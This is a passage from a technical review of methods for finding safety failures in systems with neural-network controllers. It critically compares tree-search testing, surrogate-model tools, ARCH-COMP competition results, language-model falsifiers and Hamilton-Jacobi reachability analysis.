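The experiment used LiteRacer, which the KCL Autonomous Robots Lab describes as a lightweight simulator for developing and benchmarking verification techniques. The car is 0.2 units wide and 0.4 long, has a top speed of 0.4 units per second, and receives a lidar image of 100 × 50 pixels once a second. Elimelech and colleagues trained the car's network by reinforcement learning until the car appeared to drive as intended. The track is a wavy strip 1.6 units wide, and each scene has three round obstacles with a radius of 0.1 units. The search therefore varies six numbers, two for each obstacle. The easy, medium and hard tracks have the same width and curve but are 9.4, 15.7 and 22.0 units long, measured in a straight line.

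Each search ran 20 times on each track, with different random seeds. The table gives the average number of tests, then the average number of control loops, needed to find a failure. Every search needs a way to generate random scenes.

| Search | What else the tester supplies | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform sampling | nothing | 84 / 3,009 | 182 / 11,564 | 240 / 21,726 |
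| Genetic algorithm | a way to shift obstacles, a way to merge scenes, a distance to failure | 96 / 3,457 | 193 / 12,586 | 211 / 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | a distance to failure, suitable coordinates, optimiser settings | 59 / 2,199 | 123 / 7,901 | 156 / 14,411 |
| Random tree, new positions | nothing | 117 / 3,731 | 135 / 7,192 | 195 / 14,547 |
| Random tree, shifted positions | a way to shift obstacles | 112 / 3,354 | 133 / 6,537 | 197 / 12,673 |
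| Greedy tree | the same, plus a distance to failure | 78 / 2,509 | 115 / 5,503 | 143 / 10,372 |
| Simplified RRT | the same, plus a similarity measure for scenes | 57 / 1,766 | 96 / 4,703 | 110 / 7,518 |
| Full RRT | the same, plus a similarity measure for paths | 72 / 2,397 | 88 / 4,524 | 120 / 8,250 |

The random trees choose which node to extend at random, while the greedy tree always extends the one closest to failure.

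At one loop per second, uniform sampling on the hard track simulated about six hours of driving for each failure it found, and the simplified RRT simulated about two. Most of the reduction came from trying fewer scenes. A test took 91 loops on average with uniform sampling and 68 with the simplified RRT. If the RRT had run all 110 of its tests from the start, it would have needed about 10,000 loops, less than half of the 21,726 for uniform sampling. On the easy track, the simplified RRT and Bayesian optimisation needed almost the same number of tests (57 and 59), so the RRT's advantage over Bayesian optimisation came almost entirely from re-simulating less.

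### How much of the difference is chance

The averages over 20 attempts are imprecise. Under uniform sampling, every test has the same chance of finding a failure, so the number of tests needed follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation roughly equals its mean. The average of 20 attempts therefore has a standard error of about 22% of the mean, or 54 tests on the hard track. The paper shows the spread of results only for the medium track and reports no significance tests.

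If the other searches vary about as much, the gap of 130 tests between uniform sampling and the simplified RRT on the hard track is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap between the simplified RRT and Bayesian optimisation is less certain, at about one standard error in tests and nearly two in control loops. However, the simplified RRT used fewer loops on all three tracks, which is harder to explain by chance than any single result.

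The results for the random tree with new positions help check how large these errors are. It needed 26% fewer tests than uniform sampling on the medium track and 19% fewer on the hard one, although it used no knowledge of the problem. Elimelech and colleagues take this as support for the way a tree samples scenes, but probability theory gives a reason to doubt that explanation.

The tree starts from a random scene, and each move replaces some obstacles with new ones in random positions. If the obstacles' positions are independent of each other, every scene in the tree is as likely to cause a failure as a fresh random scene. But the scenes share obstacles, so they tend to fail or pass together, which lowers the chance that a given number of tests includes at least one failure. For example, two independent tests with a 1% failure rate have a 1.99% chance of finding a failure, while two identical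 tests have a 1% chance. So on average, this tree cannot find a failure in fewer tests than uniform sampling. Its apparent advantage must be due to chance or to an implementation detail that the paper does not describe.

The same reasoning helps explain the result on the easy track, where both random trees did worse than uniform sampling (117 and 112 tests against 84). Elimelech and colleagues suggest that the extra complexity was counterproductive on an easy problem. A simpler explanation is that similar tests are partly redundant, though a gap this size could also be due to chance.

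The saving from partial re-simulation seems real. On the hard track, tests in the random tree with new positions took 75 loops each, 18% fewer than with uniform sampling. If obstacles are spread evenly along the track, and a move is equally likely to replace one, two or three of them, the change should come into view after about 16% of the run on average, close to the measured saving.

### Where the guided trees gain

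On the hard track, the trees that use the distance to failure needed far fewer tests than the random trees. Elimelech and colleagues give a plausible reason in an appendix on theory. The car failed only with particular combinations of obstacle positions, and shifting one obstacle slightly could make the car pass it on the other side, so that the distance to failure jumped. The failures therefore lay in many small, scattered regions. A tree can try many variations of a scene that almost caused a crash, and go back to an older scene if those variations don't lead to a failure.

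The size of the shifts may also explain why the trees did relatively better on longer tracks. A shift of 2 units is about a fifth of the easy track's length but less than a tenth of the hard track's, so a changed scene on the hard track keeps more of what made the original dangerous. The track is only 1.6 units wide, so a sideways shift of that size preserves very little. Smaller sideways shifts might work better, but the experiment used only one setting.

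Two of the appendix's arguments are weaker. One is that optimisers discard earlier samples and so cannot return to them. This is true of the genetic algorithm, which keeps only its latest generation, but the surrogate model in Bayesian optimisation uses every earlier result. The other is that a search should compare the car's paths as well as the scenes, because different arrangements of obstacles can produce the same path. The full RRT does this, yet on the hard track it needed slightly more tests and loops than the simplified version. Elimelech and colleagues reply that the full RRT does better if the simulations of random scenes are not counted. That holds on the medium and hard tracks, but on the easy track the full RRT needed 1,987 loops and the simplified version 1,766. In practice, a tester has to run those simulations too.

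Redundancy among similar tests is an inherent theoretical drawback of meta-planning compared with optimisation, at least when failures are common or the search has no useful guidance. The appendix also contains the claim that meta-planning has no such drawback, which is wrong in those cases.

Meta-planning does not require a measure of how close a run came to failure, which Elimelech and colleagues present as an advantage over methods that need STL robustness. In their December 2024 preprint, they say that robustness is not well defined for this car, while in the journal version they call it only "non-trivial". But for runs without a collision, the distance to failure they use is the robustness of the requirement never to touch an obstacle or a shoulder. Every tree that clearly beat uniform sampling used this distance.

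### How strong the baselines were

The Bayesian optimiser was an open-source Python package with its default settings. Elimelech and colleagues described each obstacle by its distance along the track and its closeness to the right shoulder, because the optimiser requires a fixed range for each variable and ordinary coordinates would not have provided one. They rank Bayesian optimisation as the method that needs the most expert knowledge.

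Bayesian optimisation also had a handicap, described in the appendix. It treats the three obstacles as numbered, although swapping two of them changes nothing for the car. Three obstacles can be numbered in six ways, so each scene appears at six points in the search space, and the surrogate model has to learn about each separately. Always listing the obstacles in order along the track would remove the duplicates. The experiment did not include this or any other tuning, so it shows only that the simplified RRT probably beats Bayesian optimisation with default settings.

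The genetic algorithm was probably weak too. It had a population of only four scenes, and it produced half of each new generation by merging two scenes. According to the appendix, combining the obstacles from two near misses does not necessarily produce another near miss.

The preprint covered only the medium track, and its averages match the journal's except for the genetic algorithm's control loops, which number 10,030 in the preprint and 12,586 in the journal. The journal's figure is more believable. The preprint's works out to 52 loops per test, but a complete run on that track took about 64 loops with uniform sampling, and the genetic algorithm could not reuse earlier runs.

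### What the experiment says about larger systems

The number of control loops rose from the easy track to the hard one by a factor of 7.2 for uniform sampling, 6.6 for Bayesian optimisation and 4.3 for the simplified RRT. The smaller increase is encouraging for the RRT, but the tracks differed only in length. The search had six variables and the network was the same on every track, so the results do not show how any of the methods would perform with 20 obstacles or a much larger network.

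Failures were also fairly common. Uniform sampling found one in 240 scenes on the hard track, and a car ready for public roads should fail far less often. Good guidance would be more valuable if failures were rarer, but there might also be no near misses to guide the search.

Counting control loops also ignores how much of the work can run in parallel. With enough computers, a tester could run 240 random scenes in the time it takes to run one, whereas a tree search has to finish one test before choosing the next. Nazaria cites a verification task that took about 27 hours on 64 eight-core machines and would have taken more than 200 days if the simulations had run sequentially. Elimelech and colleagues list a planner that can use parallel simulation as future work.

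Elimelech and colleagues also do not report how many of the collisions a better controller than the network could have avoided. Three obstacles side by side block at most 0.6 units of the track's 1.6-unit width, so there is always a gap of at least 0.25 units for a car 0.2 units wide. But the car can turn its wheels by only 10 degrees a second, so it might not be able to reach the gap in time.

Tuncali and Fainekos designed their search to deal with this problem. They score each run as

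R = (1 + s)(v² + t²),

where s is the fraction of the car's side involved in the collision, v is the relative speed at impact, and t is the shortest time to collision during the run. For a near miss, they work out s and v as if the vehicles had kept going without changing speed or direction. The lowest scores go to slow, glancing collisions and the narrowest escapes, where a small change in steering or speed would have changed the outcome. Meta-planning accepts any measure of distance to failure, so it could use this score.

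Compositional falsification instead handles avoidability by simulating the system with a perfect component and setting aside the starts that are unsafe even then. The experiment did not include a compositional method. Both versions of the paper mention the 2019 article by Dreossi and colleagues once, in the same passage. They group it with another work that uses feedback from the network to guide the search, and say that their method does not assume access to such knowledge. Neither version discusses the region of uncertainty or splitting the system.

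This car would have been a difficult case for a compositional method, because its network outputs acceleration and steering directly. The emergency braking model suits a comparison better, because it has a separate yes-or-no classifier and meta-planning could also search its scenes. Both methods would have to be run on that model, because the existing figures aren't comparable. The simplified RRT used 7,518 network evaluations on the hard track and Dreossi and colleagues used 1,000 to map each classifier, but on different networks in systems with different failure rates.

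## Trials and competitions on shared control benchmarks

The car in LiteRacer steers by what its lidar detects, so a tester has to vary the scene. Many neural controllers take simpler inputs. For example, a network that holds a magnet in the air takes the magnet's position and a target position set from outside the control loop. A tester can choose the target signal freely and describe it with a few numbers. Several public benchmarks either take a signal like this or start from an initial state described by a few numbers, and researchers have run many whole-system searches on them.

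### A linear stand-in for the controller

Running a neural controller can take longer than simulating the machine it controls. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) timed PSY-TaLiRo, an established open-source falsification tool, on a simulated car that a network keeps near the centre of a road. Over 50 searches, running the network took 408.7 seconds, or 79% of the total time, and simulating the car's physics took 14%. Their own tool, Synthify, saves most of the time spent running the network by replacing it with a linear formula during the search.

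The car's network reads the angle η between the car's heading and the road, and the distance d from the centreline. It returns a steering command δ. Synthify's replacement, or proxy, for this network was

δ = 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272.

The method has four steps:

1. Build the proxy. Synthify starts with random coefficients, tries 50 random variations at a time, and moves the coefficients towards the variations whose outputs are closest to the network's.
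2. Pick one part of the specification to violate.
3. Search for a starting state that violates it, with the proxy in control. The search uses simulated annealing, which changes the current state at random and keeps the change if robustness falls. It sometimes keeps a worse state too, which helps it leave local minima.
4. Replay any violation with the real network. If the real network avoids the violation, adjust the proxy to match the network better on that run, and continue.

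The second step chooses which safety limit to try to break. The car has four limits, since it must keep η between −90° and 90° and d between −2 and 2 metres. The robustness of limits joined by "and" is the smallest of their individual values, so a search on all four at once keeps returning to whichever is easiest to break, and PSY-TaLiRo broke only the two angle limits in its 50 searches. Synthify picks a limit at random 90% of the time and otherwise picks the one with the lowest robustness so far.

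Splitting the specification clearly helps. Across the eight test systems, Synthify broke an average of 83.9% of the individual limits when the specification was split and 46.0% when it searched on the whole specification. The 90% setting matters less than it appears to from the tuning experiment. It broke 93.3% of the limits there, against 83.3% for a purely random choice, but averaged 83.9% in the main experiment. The 10-point tuning gain is therefore barely larger than the 9.4-point gap between the two measurements of the same setting.

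Shi and colleagues took the eight systems from a published set of 15, leaving out seven that had shown no violations in earlier work. Each tool made 50 searches per system, with up to 100 annealing steps per search. In a separate test, each tool searched for ten minutes. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| System | Successful searches, PSY-TaLiRo | Successful searches, Synthify | Violations in ten minutes, PSY-TaLiRo | Violations in ten minutes, Synthify |
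| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart with a pole | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8 | 561.1 |
| Pendulum | 0% | 100% | 0 | 23.9 |
| Quadcopter | 99.0% | 100% | 82.4 | 177.1 |
| Self-driving car | 96.2% | 100% | 59.9 | 150.9 |
| Lane keeping | 0% | 100% | 0 | 159.3 |
| Four-car platoon | 42.0% | 100% | 5.7 | 626.6 |
| Eight-car platoon | 0% | 100% | 0 | 472.0 |
| Oscillator | 99.0% | 100% | 90.1 | 470.7 |

The paper highlights an 83.5% higher success rate, which is a relative increase from an average of 54.5% to 100%. Nearly all of the increase came from four systems. On the other four, PSY-TaLiRo already succeeded in at least 96% of searches.

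Shi and colleagues also report that Synthify finds a single violation 12.8 times faster than PSY-TaLiRo, averaging 2.6 seconds against 33.2. This comparison covers only the five systems on which PSY-TaLiRo found violations, and the four-car platoon (1.0 second against 129.2) accounts for most of the difference. Without the platoon, the averages are 3.0 and 9.2 seconds, a threefold speed-up. But the comparison also excludes Synthify's largest advantage, which was on the three systems where PSY-TaLiRo found no violations.

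Synthify took 9.1 seconds on average to build its proxy, so it cannot have found its first violation in the reported 2.6 seconds. The reported times are close to ten minutes divided by the number of violations. On the cart, for example, 600 seconds divided by 561.1 violations gives 1.1 seconds, which matches the reported figure. This calculation spreads the time spent building the proxy over hundreds of violations. For a tester who wants only one counterexample, adding 9.1 seconds brings the time to about 10 to 15 seconds on each of the five systems. PSY-TaLiRo needed 6.1, 6.8 and 8.3 seconds on three of them, so it would probably have finished first there. The times for 50 searches do include all the time spent building the proxy, and Synthify was 5.6 times faster on that measure (97 seconds against 543).

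The proxy also made searches more successful. When Shi and colleagues removed only the proxy, the success rate fell to 51.7%, about the same as PSY-TaLiRo's. This is surprising because a faster controller alone should not find more violations in a fixed number of searches. Perhaps the proxy, as a cruder controller, loses control more easily and so leads the search to starting states where the network is also weak. The proxy's outputs differed from the network's by 19% of their range on average, but it produced only about two false violations per system in 50 searches.

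Synthify requires the tester to be able to run the network separately from the rest of the system, although Shi and colleagues describe the method as black-box. Both Synthify and compositional falsification replace the network with a simple stand-in, but Synthify's proxy imitates the network, whereas compositional falsification uses perfect and always-wrong classifiers to show where the network's mistakes could matter.

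The linear formula also restricts Synthify to controllers with few inputs, because it needs a coefficient for every input value. This is impractical for camera images. Shi and colleagues name image inputs as the method's main limitation and suggest compressing the images or using a small neural network as the proxy.

### The ARCH-COMP rules and neural benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that test or verify control systems, and has had a falsification category since 2017. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results, and *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives those of the year before. Each tool gets ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The teams run the tools on their own machines, and the organisers replay the submitted inputs where their checking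 software allows.

There are two input formats. In the free format, each team chooses the shape of its input signals within set limits. The fixed format prescribes the shape, so every tool searches the same few numbers. The fixed format gives a fairer comparison of search methods because results in the free format also depend on how well each team chose its signal shape.

Most of the benchmark models, such as an automatic gearbox and a line of five cars, contain no neural network. Two have neural controllers. In the first, the network moves a levitating magnet to a target position between 1 and 3. The fixed format divides the 40-second run into three parts with a constant target in each, so the search has three variables. The free format allows the target to jump as often as every three seconds. The competition sets three requirements for the magnet:

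- **NN** requires the magnet to recover from every disturbance. Whenever its distance from the target exceeds 0.005 + 0.03 × target, it must return within that tolerance in two seconds and stay there for one second.
- **NN with β = 0.04** is the same with 0.04 in place of 0.03. The wider tolerance makes it harder to violate.
- **NNx** restricts the target to between 1.95 and 2.05. The magnet must first rise above 3.2 and then settle near 2 on a set schedule. Breaking any part of the schedule counts as a violation.

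The second neural model is a steam condenser (SC) with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The search varies an input between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds into the run. The fixed format uses 20 input values.

The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten on the magnet, followed by the average number of simulations in those trials. A dash means the tables have no result. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so its row shows its 2025 results.

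| Search | NN, free | NN, fixed | NN β = 0.04, free | NN β = 0.04, fixed | NNx, free | NNx, fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 10 (38.6) | 10 (277.2) | – | – | – | 8 (457.1) |
| ARIsTEO | 3 (25.0) | 10 (129.2) | 0 | 4 (357.8) | 0 | 10 (141.5) |
| ATheNA | 10 (198.3) | 10 (52.9) | 0 | 1 (305.0) | 0 | 10 (227.6) |
| ForeSee | 10 (72.9) | 10 (126.6) | 9 (326.1) | 5 (808.8) | 0 | 0 |
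| PSY-TaLiRo | 10 (366.9) | 10 (75.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (143.7) |
| GLLMPro | – | 10 (158.2) | – | 10 (170.1) | – | – |
| FReaK (2025) | 10 (2.0) | 10 (37.2) | 10 (30.9) | 10 (534.0) | 10 (192.3) | 10 (165.3) |

ARIsTEO searches an approximation of the system that takes less compute to run, then tests its findings on the real system. ATheNA combines robustness with a score its team writes by hand for each requirement. ForeSee works on one part of a requirement at a time to avoid comparing quantities in different units. GLLMPro uses a language model to generate inputs. PSY-TaLiRo (listed as Ψ-TaLiRo in the competition) used Bayesian optimisation in the competition and simulated annealing in the Synthify experiment.

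The averages exclude failed trials, so tools that often fail look more efficient than they are. ARIsTEO's average of 25.0 simulations on NN with free inputs is the second lowest, but seven of its ten trials found no violation. If those seven trials each used the full 1,500 simulations, ARIsTEO used about 3,500 simulations per violation found.

Some results are also not strictly comparable. PSY-TaLiRo shared one budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model, so its zeros are weaker evidence against it than they appear, and its 2026 results were copied from 2025. The 2025 tables list averages of 4,000 to 7,000 simulations for FlexiFal on three synthetic benchmarks, far above the limit. With only ten trials, an average can easily be off by a third. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner in either year.

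### Searching a fitted model of the whole system

FReaK had the best record on the neural benchmarks in 2025. It succeeded in every trial it reported on them and was the only tool to violate either NNx or SC with free inputs. On SC with free inputs, it succeeded in all ten trials with an average of 45.1 simulations, while five other tools found no violation in 1,500 simulations per trial. Every tool that tried SC with fixed inputs failed, but FReaK has no entry for it. FReaK did not take part in 2026, and no tool violated SC that year.

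FReaK fits an approximation of the whole closed loop, network included, to simulated runs. Its model is linear, which makes it easy to analyse, and it gets round the fact that real systems are not linear with an idea from Koopman operator theory. The idea is to track extra quantities that turn a nonlinear rule into a linear one. Suppose a system has two variables that change at each step as follows:

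x → 0.9x,  y → 0.5y + x².

The square makes the second rule nonlinear. If we also track z = x², the rules become

x → 0.9x,  y → 0.5y + z,  z → 0.81z,

which are all linear and exactly equivalent to the original. Most systems have no finite list of extra quantities that works perfectly, so the fitted model is usually only approximate. FReaK uses up to 20 extra quantities, each a wave-like function of the state with a randomly chosen frequency.

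FReaK then computes the linear model's reachable set, which contains all the states that the permitted inputs could lead to. It writes the specification as constraints on the model's variables, with integer variables for choices such as when an "eventually" condition holds. A standard solver finds the run in this set with the lowest robustness, and FReaK tries that run's input on the real simulator. If the real run satisfies the specification, FReaK adds it to the data, refits the model and repeats these steps.

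FReaK needed an average of only 2.0 simulations on NN with free inputs. The first simulation is random and only supplies data, so FReaK typically found a violation with the first input it calculated. The fixed format was harder, and the average rose from 2.0 to 37.2 on NN and from 30.9 to 534.0 on the version with the wider tolerance. With free inputs, the solver can choose the timing and size of many target changes together, whereas the fixed format leaves only three values to choose.

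A similar advantage may explain the condenser result. ATheNA's hand-written score for this benchmark rewards large swings in the steam flow near the end of the run, which suggests that a violation needs a well-timed series of changes. A random signal would seldom contain such a series, but a solver with a reasonable model of the system can calculate it directly.

These counts omit the computation between simulations. FReaK fits a model, computes reachable sets and solves an optimisation problem before each new run, and the competition does not compare computing time. This extra computation hardly matters for a simulator that takes hours per run, but for a small model like the magnet it could take longer than hundreds of random simulations.

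*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) uses the same cycle with a nonlinear model. A neural ODE is a differential equation in which a neural network supplies the rate of change, dx/dt. Engineers can write any physics they already know into the equation, so the network learns only the rest. Kötz and colleagues then use symbolic regression to find a short formula that fits the trained network's outputs. An optimal-control solver uses the formula to find an input with the lowest possible robustness, and they test that input on the real system.

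Kötz and colleagues report that, on benchmarks from the 2024 competition, their method needed orders of magnitude fewer runs than optimisation methods that do not model the system's motion. This does not show that it outperforms FReaK, which does model the motion. The case for a nonlinear model is strongest where a linear one fits badly, for example in a system that can settle into several states.

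*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025) presents FlexiFal, a tool that offers two kinds of surrogate model. One is a neural network that imitates the system, so FlexiFal can use existing attacks on neural networks. The other, which the team entered in ARCH-COMP, is a decision tree that predicts robustness from the inputs. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "throttle above 80 in the first five seconds". If a path predicts negative robustness, FlexiFal draws inputs that meet its conditions and simulates them.

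A tree needs many runs before its predictions are useful. On the fixed-format requirement CC1, which limits the gap between two cars in the line, FlexiFal needed 192 simulations on average in 2026 and random sampling needed 16.4. But on AFC33, a harder engine requirement, FlexiFal succeeded ten times with an average of 170 simulations, while random sampling found no violations. Kundu and colleagues chose the size of the initial data set by trial and error for each problem, and the reported simulation counts do not seem to include those attempts. FlexiFal has no results on the magnet or the condenser.

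### Where random sampling was enough

With free inputs, random sampling beat all but one of the guided searches in the 2026 results for NN. It succeeded in all ten trials with an average of 38.6 simulations, while ForeSee, ATheNA and PSY-TaLiRo, which also succeeded every time, averaged 72.9, 198.3 and 366.9. This is partly because the magnet is required to recover from every change in the target, and free inputs allow a change every three seconds, so a single random signal tests the controller many times.

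The guided tools may also have used poorly chosen signals. PSY-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimisation starts with 100 random points and needed 366.9 simulations on average. Part-X, another search in the same toolbox and the only one to beat random sampling here, needed 15.2 and estimated that between 48% and 88% of its possible inputs violated the requirement. If a similar share of the Bayesian search's possible inputs had violated it, the first few random points would have ended that search. Either the two searches used quite different sets of signals or one of the results is wrong.

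In the fixed format, where all the tools search the same three numbers, random sampling was the slowest on NN. It averaged 277.2 simulations, compared with 52.9 to 158.2 for the guided tools in 2026. ATheNA had the lowest average, but its team wrote its score after studying the inside of the model, so the result partly reflects the team's knowledge. The advantage of GLLMPro, the slowest guided tool, over random sampling could easily be due to chance.

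On NNx with fixed inputs, random sampling found a violation in eight of ten trials. It used about 830 simulations per violation, including all those from the failed trials. ARIsTEO, ATheNA and PSY-TaLiRo found a violation in every trial with far fewer simulations, but ForeSee failed in all ten. A guided search can do worse than random sampling if its score leads it away from the violations.

Results are similarly mixed on the models without neural networks. On CC1 with free inputs, random sampling needed 10.4 simulations, fewer than six of the seven guided tools. Only CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool new in 2026, needed fewer, at 5.1. But on the gearbox requirement AT1, random sampling failed in all ten trials in both formats. AT1 requires the car's speed to stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds, and only very close to full throttle throughout that time does the car violate it. Random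 sampling would have to draw several high throttle values and several low brake values at once.

Part-X also estimates the fraction of inputs that violate a requirement. This would be useful when a search finds nothing, but the published estimates are not yet reliable. For the gear-change requirement AT52 with fixed inputs, Part-X gave a 95% confidence interval from zero to zero, although it found violations in every trial and random sampling found one in about 74 simulations. It gave the same interval for SC with free inputs, where FReaK found violations in all ten trials. An interval of zero is therefore weak evidence of safety. Khandait and colleagues publish the intervals without analysing them in depth.

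### Language models as falsifiers

Unlike a numerical optimiser, a language model can interpret the names of the signals. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) presents LLM-Falsifier, a tool that uses this ability. Its prompt contains the requirement in STL, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent runs with their robustness. It also includes samples of the output signals and the moment in each run that determined the robustness. The model proposes one input, the simulator runs it, and the tool adds the result to the next prompt.

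On AT1, a model whose reasoning the researchers could read concluded that it needed high throttle and low brake, and its first attempt broke the speed limit. Signal names made a large difference here. When the prompt gave only numbered inputs and robustness values, GPT-5 nano, a small model, needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten trials. When the prompt also included the names and the requirement, it succeeded in every trial and needed 1.4 simulations on average. But on CC5, another requirement for the line of cars, the success rate fell from ten out of ten with the least context to seven with the most.

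In the main experiment, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used GPT-5 mini with a limit of 100 simulations and compared its results with the 2025 competition results for free inputs. They rank it first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties with FReaK. On six requirements, it found a violation in the first simulation of every trial. Their table shows random sampling finding no violations on four requirements, but the competition never ran random sampling on those four.

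LLM-Falsifier did much worse on neural controllers. It violated NN in only one trial out of ten, after 97 simulations, and never violated SC or the version of NN with the wider tolerance. Random sampling, which averaged 38.6 simulations in the competition, would succeed within 100 in about nine trials out of ten. This comparison is somewhat unfair to LLM-Falsifier, which used PSY-TaLiRo's signal shapes, and these may make violations rarer. But the magnet has no obvious equivalent of "more throttle means more speed", and FReaK needed only 2.0 simulations on average. This still suggests that knowing what a signal means helps little when the failure depends on the fine detail of a network's response.

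NNx appears to be an exception, since LLM-Falsifier violated it on the first attempt in all ten trials. Reasoning about the requirement cannot be the cause, because GPT-5 nano did the same with the most basic prompt, which did not state the requirement. The violation may lie at an extreme of the permitted range, where a model that begins with the highest or lowest values would find it at once but random points would seldom come close. ATheNA's hand-written score for NNx fits this explanation, since it pushes the target upwards. A difference between this set-up and the competition's could also explain the result.

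GLLMPro, the language-model entrant in the 2026 competition, did better on the magnet with fixed inputs and the full 1,500 simulations. It used GPT-5 with low reasoning effort to generate up to eight inputs at a time. On the version of NN with the wider tolerance, it was the only 2026 tool to succeed in all ten trials, averaging 170.1 simulations, compared with 534.0 for FReaK the year before. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can usefully search for violations in a system with a neural controller, although the model had to choose only three numbers.

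Both tools used models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks have also been public for years, so a model might reproduce a known answer from its training data instead of working it out. Removing the signal names made AT1 harder, but that would happen whether the model was recalling an answer or working it out. Testing a model on benchmarks written after its training would show which it was doing.

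Running fewer simulations does not always save time. GPT-5 mini averaged 82 seconds per step on the gearbox model, so a five-step search took almost seven minutes. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues recommend the method mainly for slow simulators.

### The verification category

A separate ARCH-COMP category covers proofs about neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, including cruise control and aircraft collision avoidance. The tools use the plant's equations and the network's weights to calculate a set that contains every state the system could reach from a given range of starting states. If that set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe from every start in the range. The proofs cover narrow ranges and small networks. The cruise-control benchmark, for example, allows starting speeds between 30 and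 30.2 and uses a network with five layers of 20 neurons. Some tools also look for violations. CORA simulates random runs first and, if one fails, confirms the failure with its set calculations, because an ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors. All four tools ran on the same hardware, so their computing times are easier to compare than those in the falsification category.

### What the benchmarks leave out

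None of the systems in these trials uses a network to interpret camera images. The braking car does, and it is difficult because a small change in the scene can make its detector miss an obstacle. Surrogate models might handle such changes badly. Even Dreossi and colleagues' map of Inception-v3 alone captured isolated errors poorly, and a model of the whole loop would have to capture the same errors along with the car's motion. FReaK's success on the magnet is therefore only weak evidence that it would work on a car with a camera.

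No entrant in the falsification category analyses the network separately from the rest of the system, so the results cannot show whether separate analysis saves work. The two neural models would also be poorly suited to testing compositional falsification. The magnet's controller returns a continuous command, so no single version of it is always wrong. The condenser's network has a memory, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Testing it on single inputs, as Dreossi and colleagues tested their classifiers on single pictures, would miss failures that build up over time.

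The competition's scoring would need to change as well. It counts complete simulations, so a compositional tool could test its network on a million pictures without adding to its score. Fair scoring would also count network evaluations and the simulations used to find the region of uncertainty.

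## Computing failures from a model of the system's motion

FReaK has to learn a model of a system's motion from simulated runs. For a car or an aircraft, engineers usually know the equations of motion already, but they cannot write down equations for the camera and the network. Several methods use the known equations of motion to calculate which starting states lead to a failure. Like whole-system search, these methods analyse the complete closed loop, but they require more knowledge of it.

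### Working backwards from the unsafe states

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) computes a system's backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the system enters an unsafe state within a given time. It uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory.

Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, counted as negative if x is itself unsafe. Let V(x, t) be the smallest value of l between time t and the end time T, for a system that is in state x at time t. For the braking car, l is the gap d, so V is the robustness of "always d > 0", computed for every starting state at once. The tube contains the states where V is zero or less. V satisfies the equation

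min{ ∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, π(x)),  l(x) − V(x, t) } = 0,  with V(x, T) = l(x).

Here π(x) is the action the controller takes in state x, and f gives the rate at which the state changes under that action. The gradient ∇V gives how V varies with each state variable, so ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes because the system is moving. If the worst moment of the run is still to come, V stays constant along the run and the first term of the equation is zero. If the worst moment is now, V equals l and the second term is zero.

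No formula for π is available because there is none for the camera, but a numerical solver needs the value of π only at the points of a grid of states. At each grid state, Chakraborty and Bansal place the vehicle in a simulator, render the image, run the network on it, and put the resulting action into the equation. The solver starts at the end time, where V equals l, and works backwards. The failures are the images rendered at states inside the tube.

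This saves work because runs overlap. Suppose the solver has already computed that the braking car crashes from 42 m at 20 m/s. It then needs only one image to decide whether the car crashes from 44 m at the same speed. If the network misses the obstacle in that image, the car is at 42 m a tenth of a second later, still at 20 m/s, and the earlier result shows that it crashes.

### An aircraft on a runway

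Chakraborty and Bansal's main example is a Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane. The aircraft's state is its sideways distance from the centreline, its position along the runway and its heading. A network estimates the sideways distance and heading from the images of a wing-mounted camera, and a simple formula turns these estimates into steering. The aircraft fails if it strays 10 m or more from the centreline.

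With 101 values for each variable, the grid had 1,030,301 states. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a separate run from every grid state, at 6 seconds each, would have taken 67.5 days. (They put the number of runs at about 10⁵, but 67.5 days is enough for nearly a million, which matches the grid.)

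That comparison suits a tester who wants to map every failing start, but a falsifier needs to find only one. Chakraborty and Bansal report that random simulation took 145 runs on average to find the subtlest failure they describe, which is under 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run. In 6.5 hours, random sampling could try 3,900 starts, so the tube is the faster way to find a failure only when fewer than about one start in 3,900 leads to it.

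In that subtle failure, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied safely. It also taxied safely from the same start at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Further along the runway, the tube near the left edge was larger at night, because the network could no longer detect the real centreline. More starts failed to the right of the centreline than to the left, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from that side.

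Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the tube for a perfect network. Starting states inside the actual network's tube but outside the perfect network's lead to failures that better perception would have prevented. Compositional falsification looks for the same failures, but it relies on an always-wrong component being the worst case. Computing the tube avoids this reliance because it uses the network's actual output in every state.

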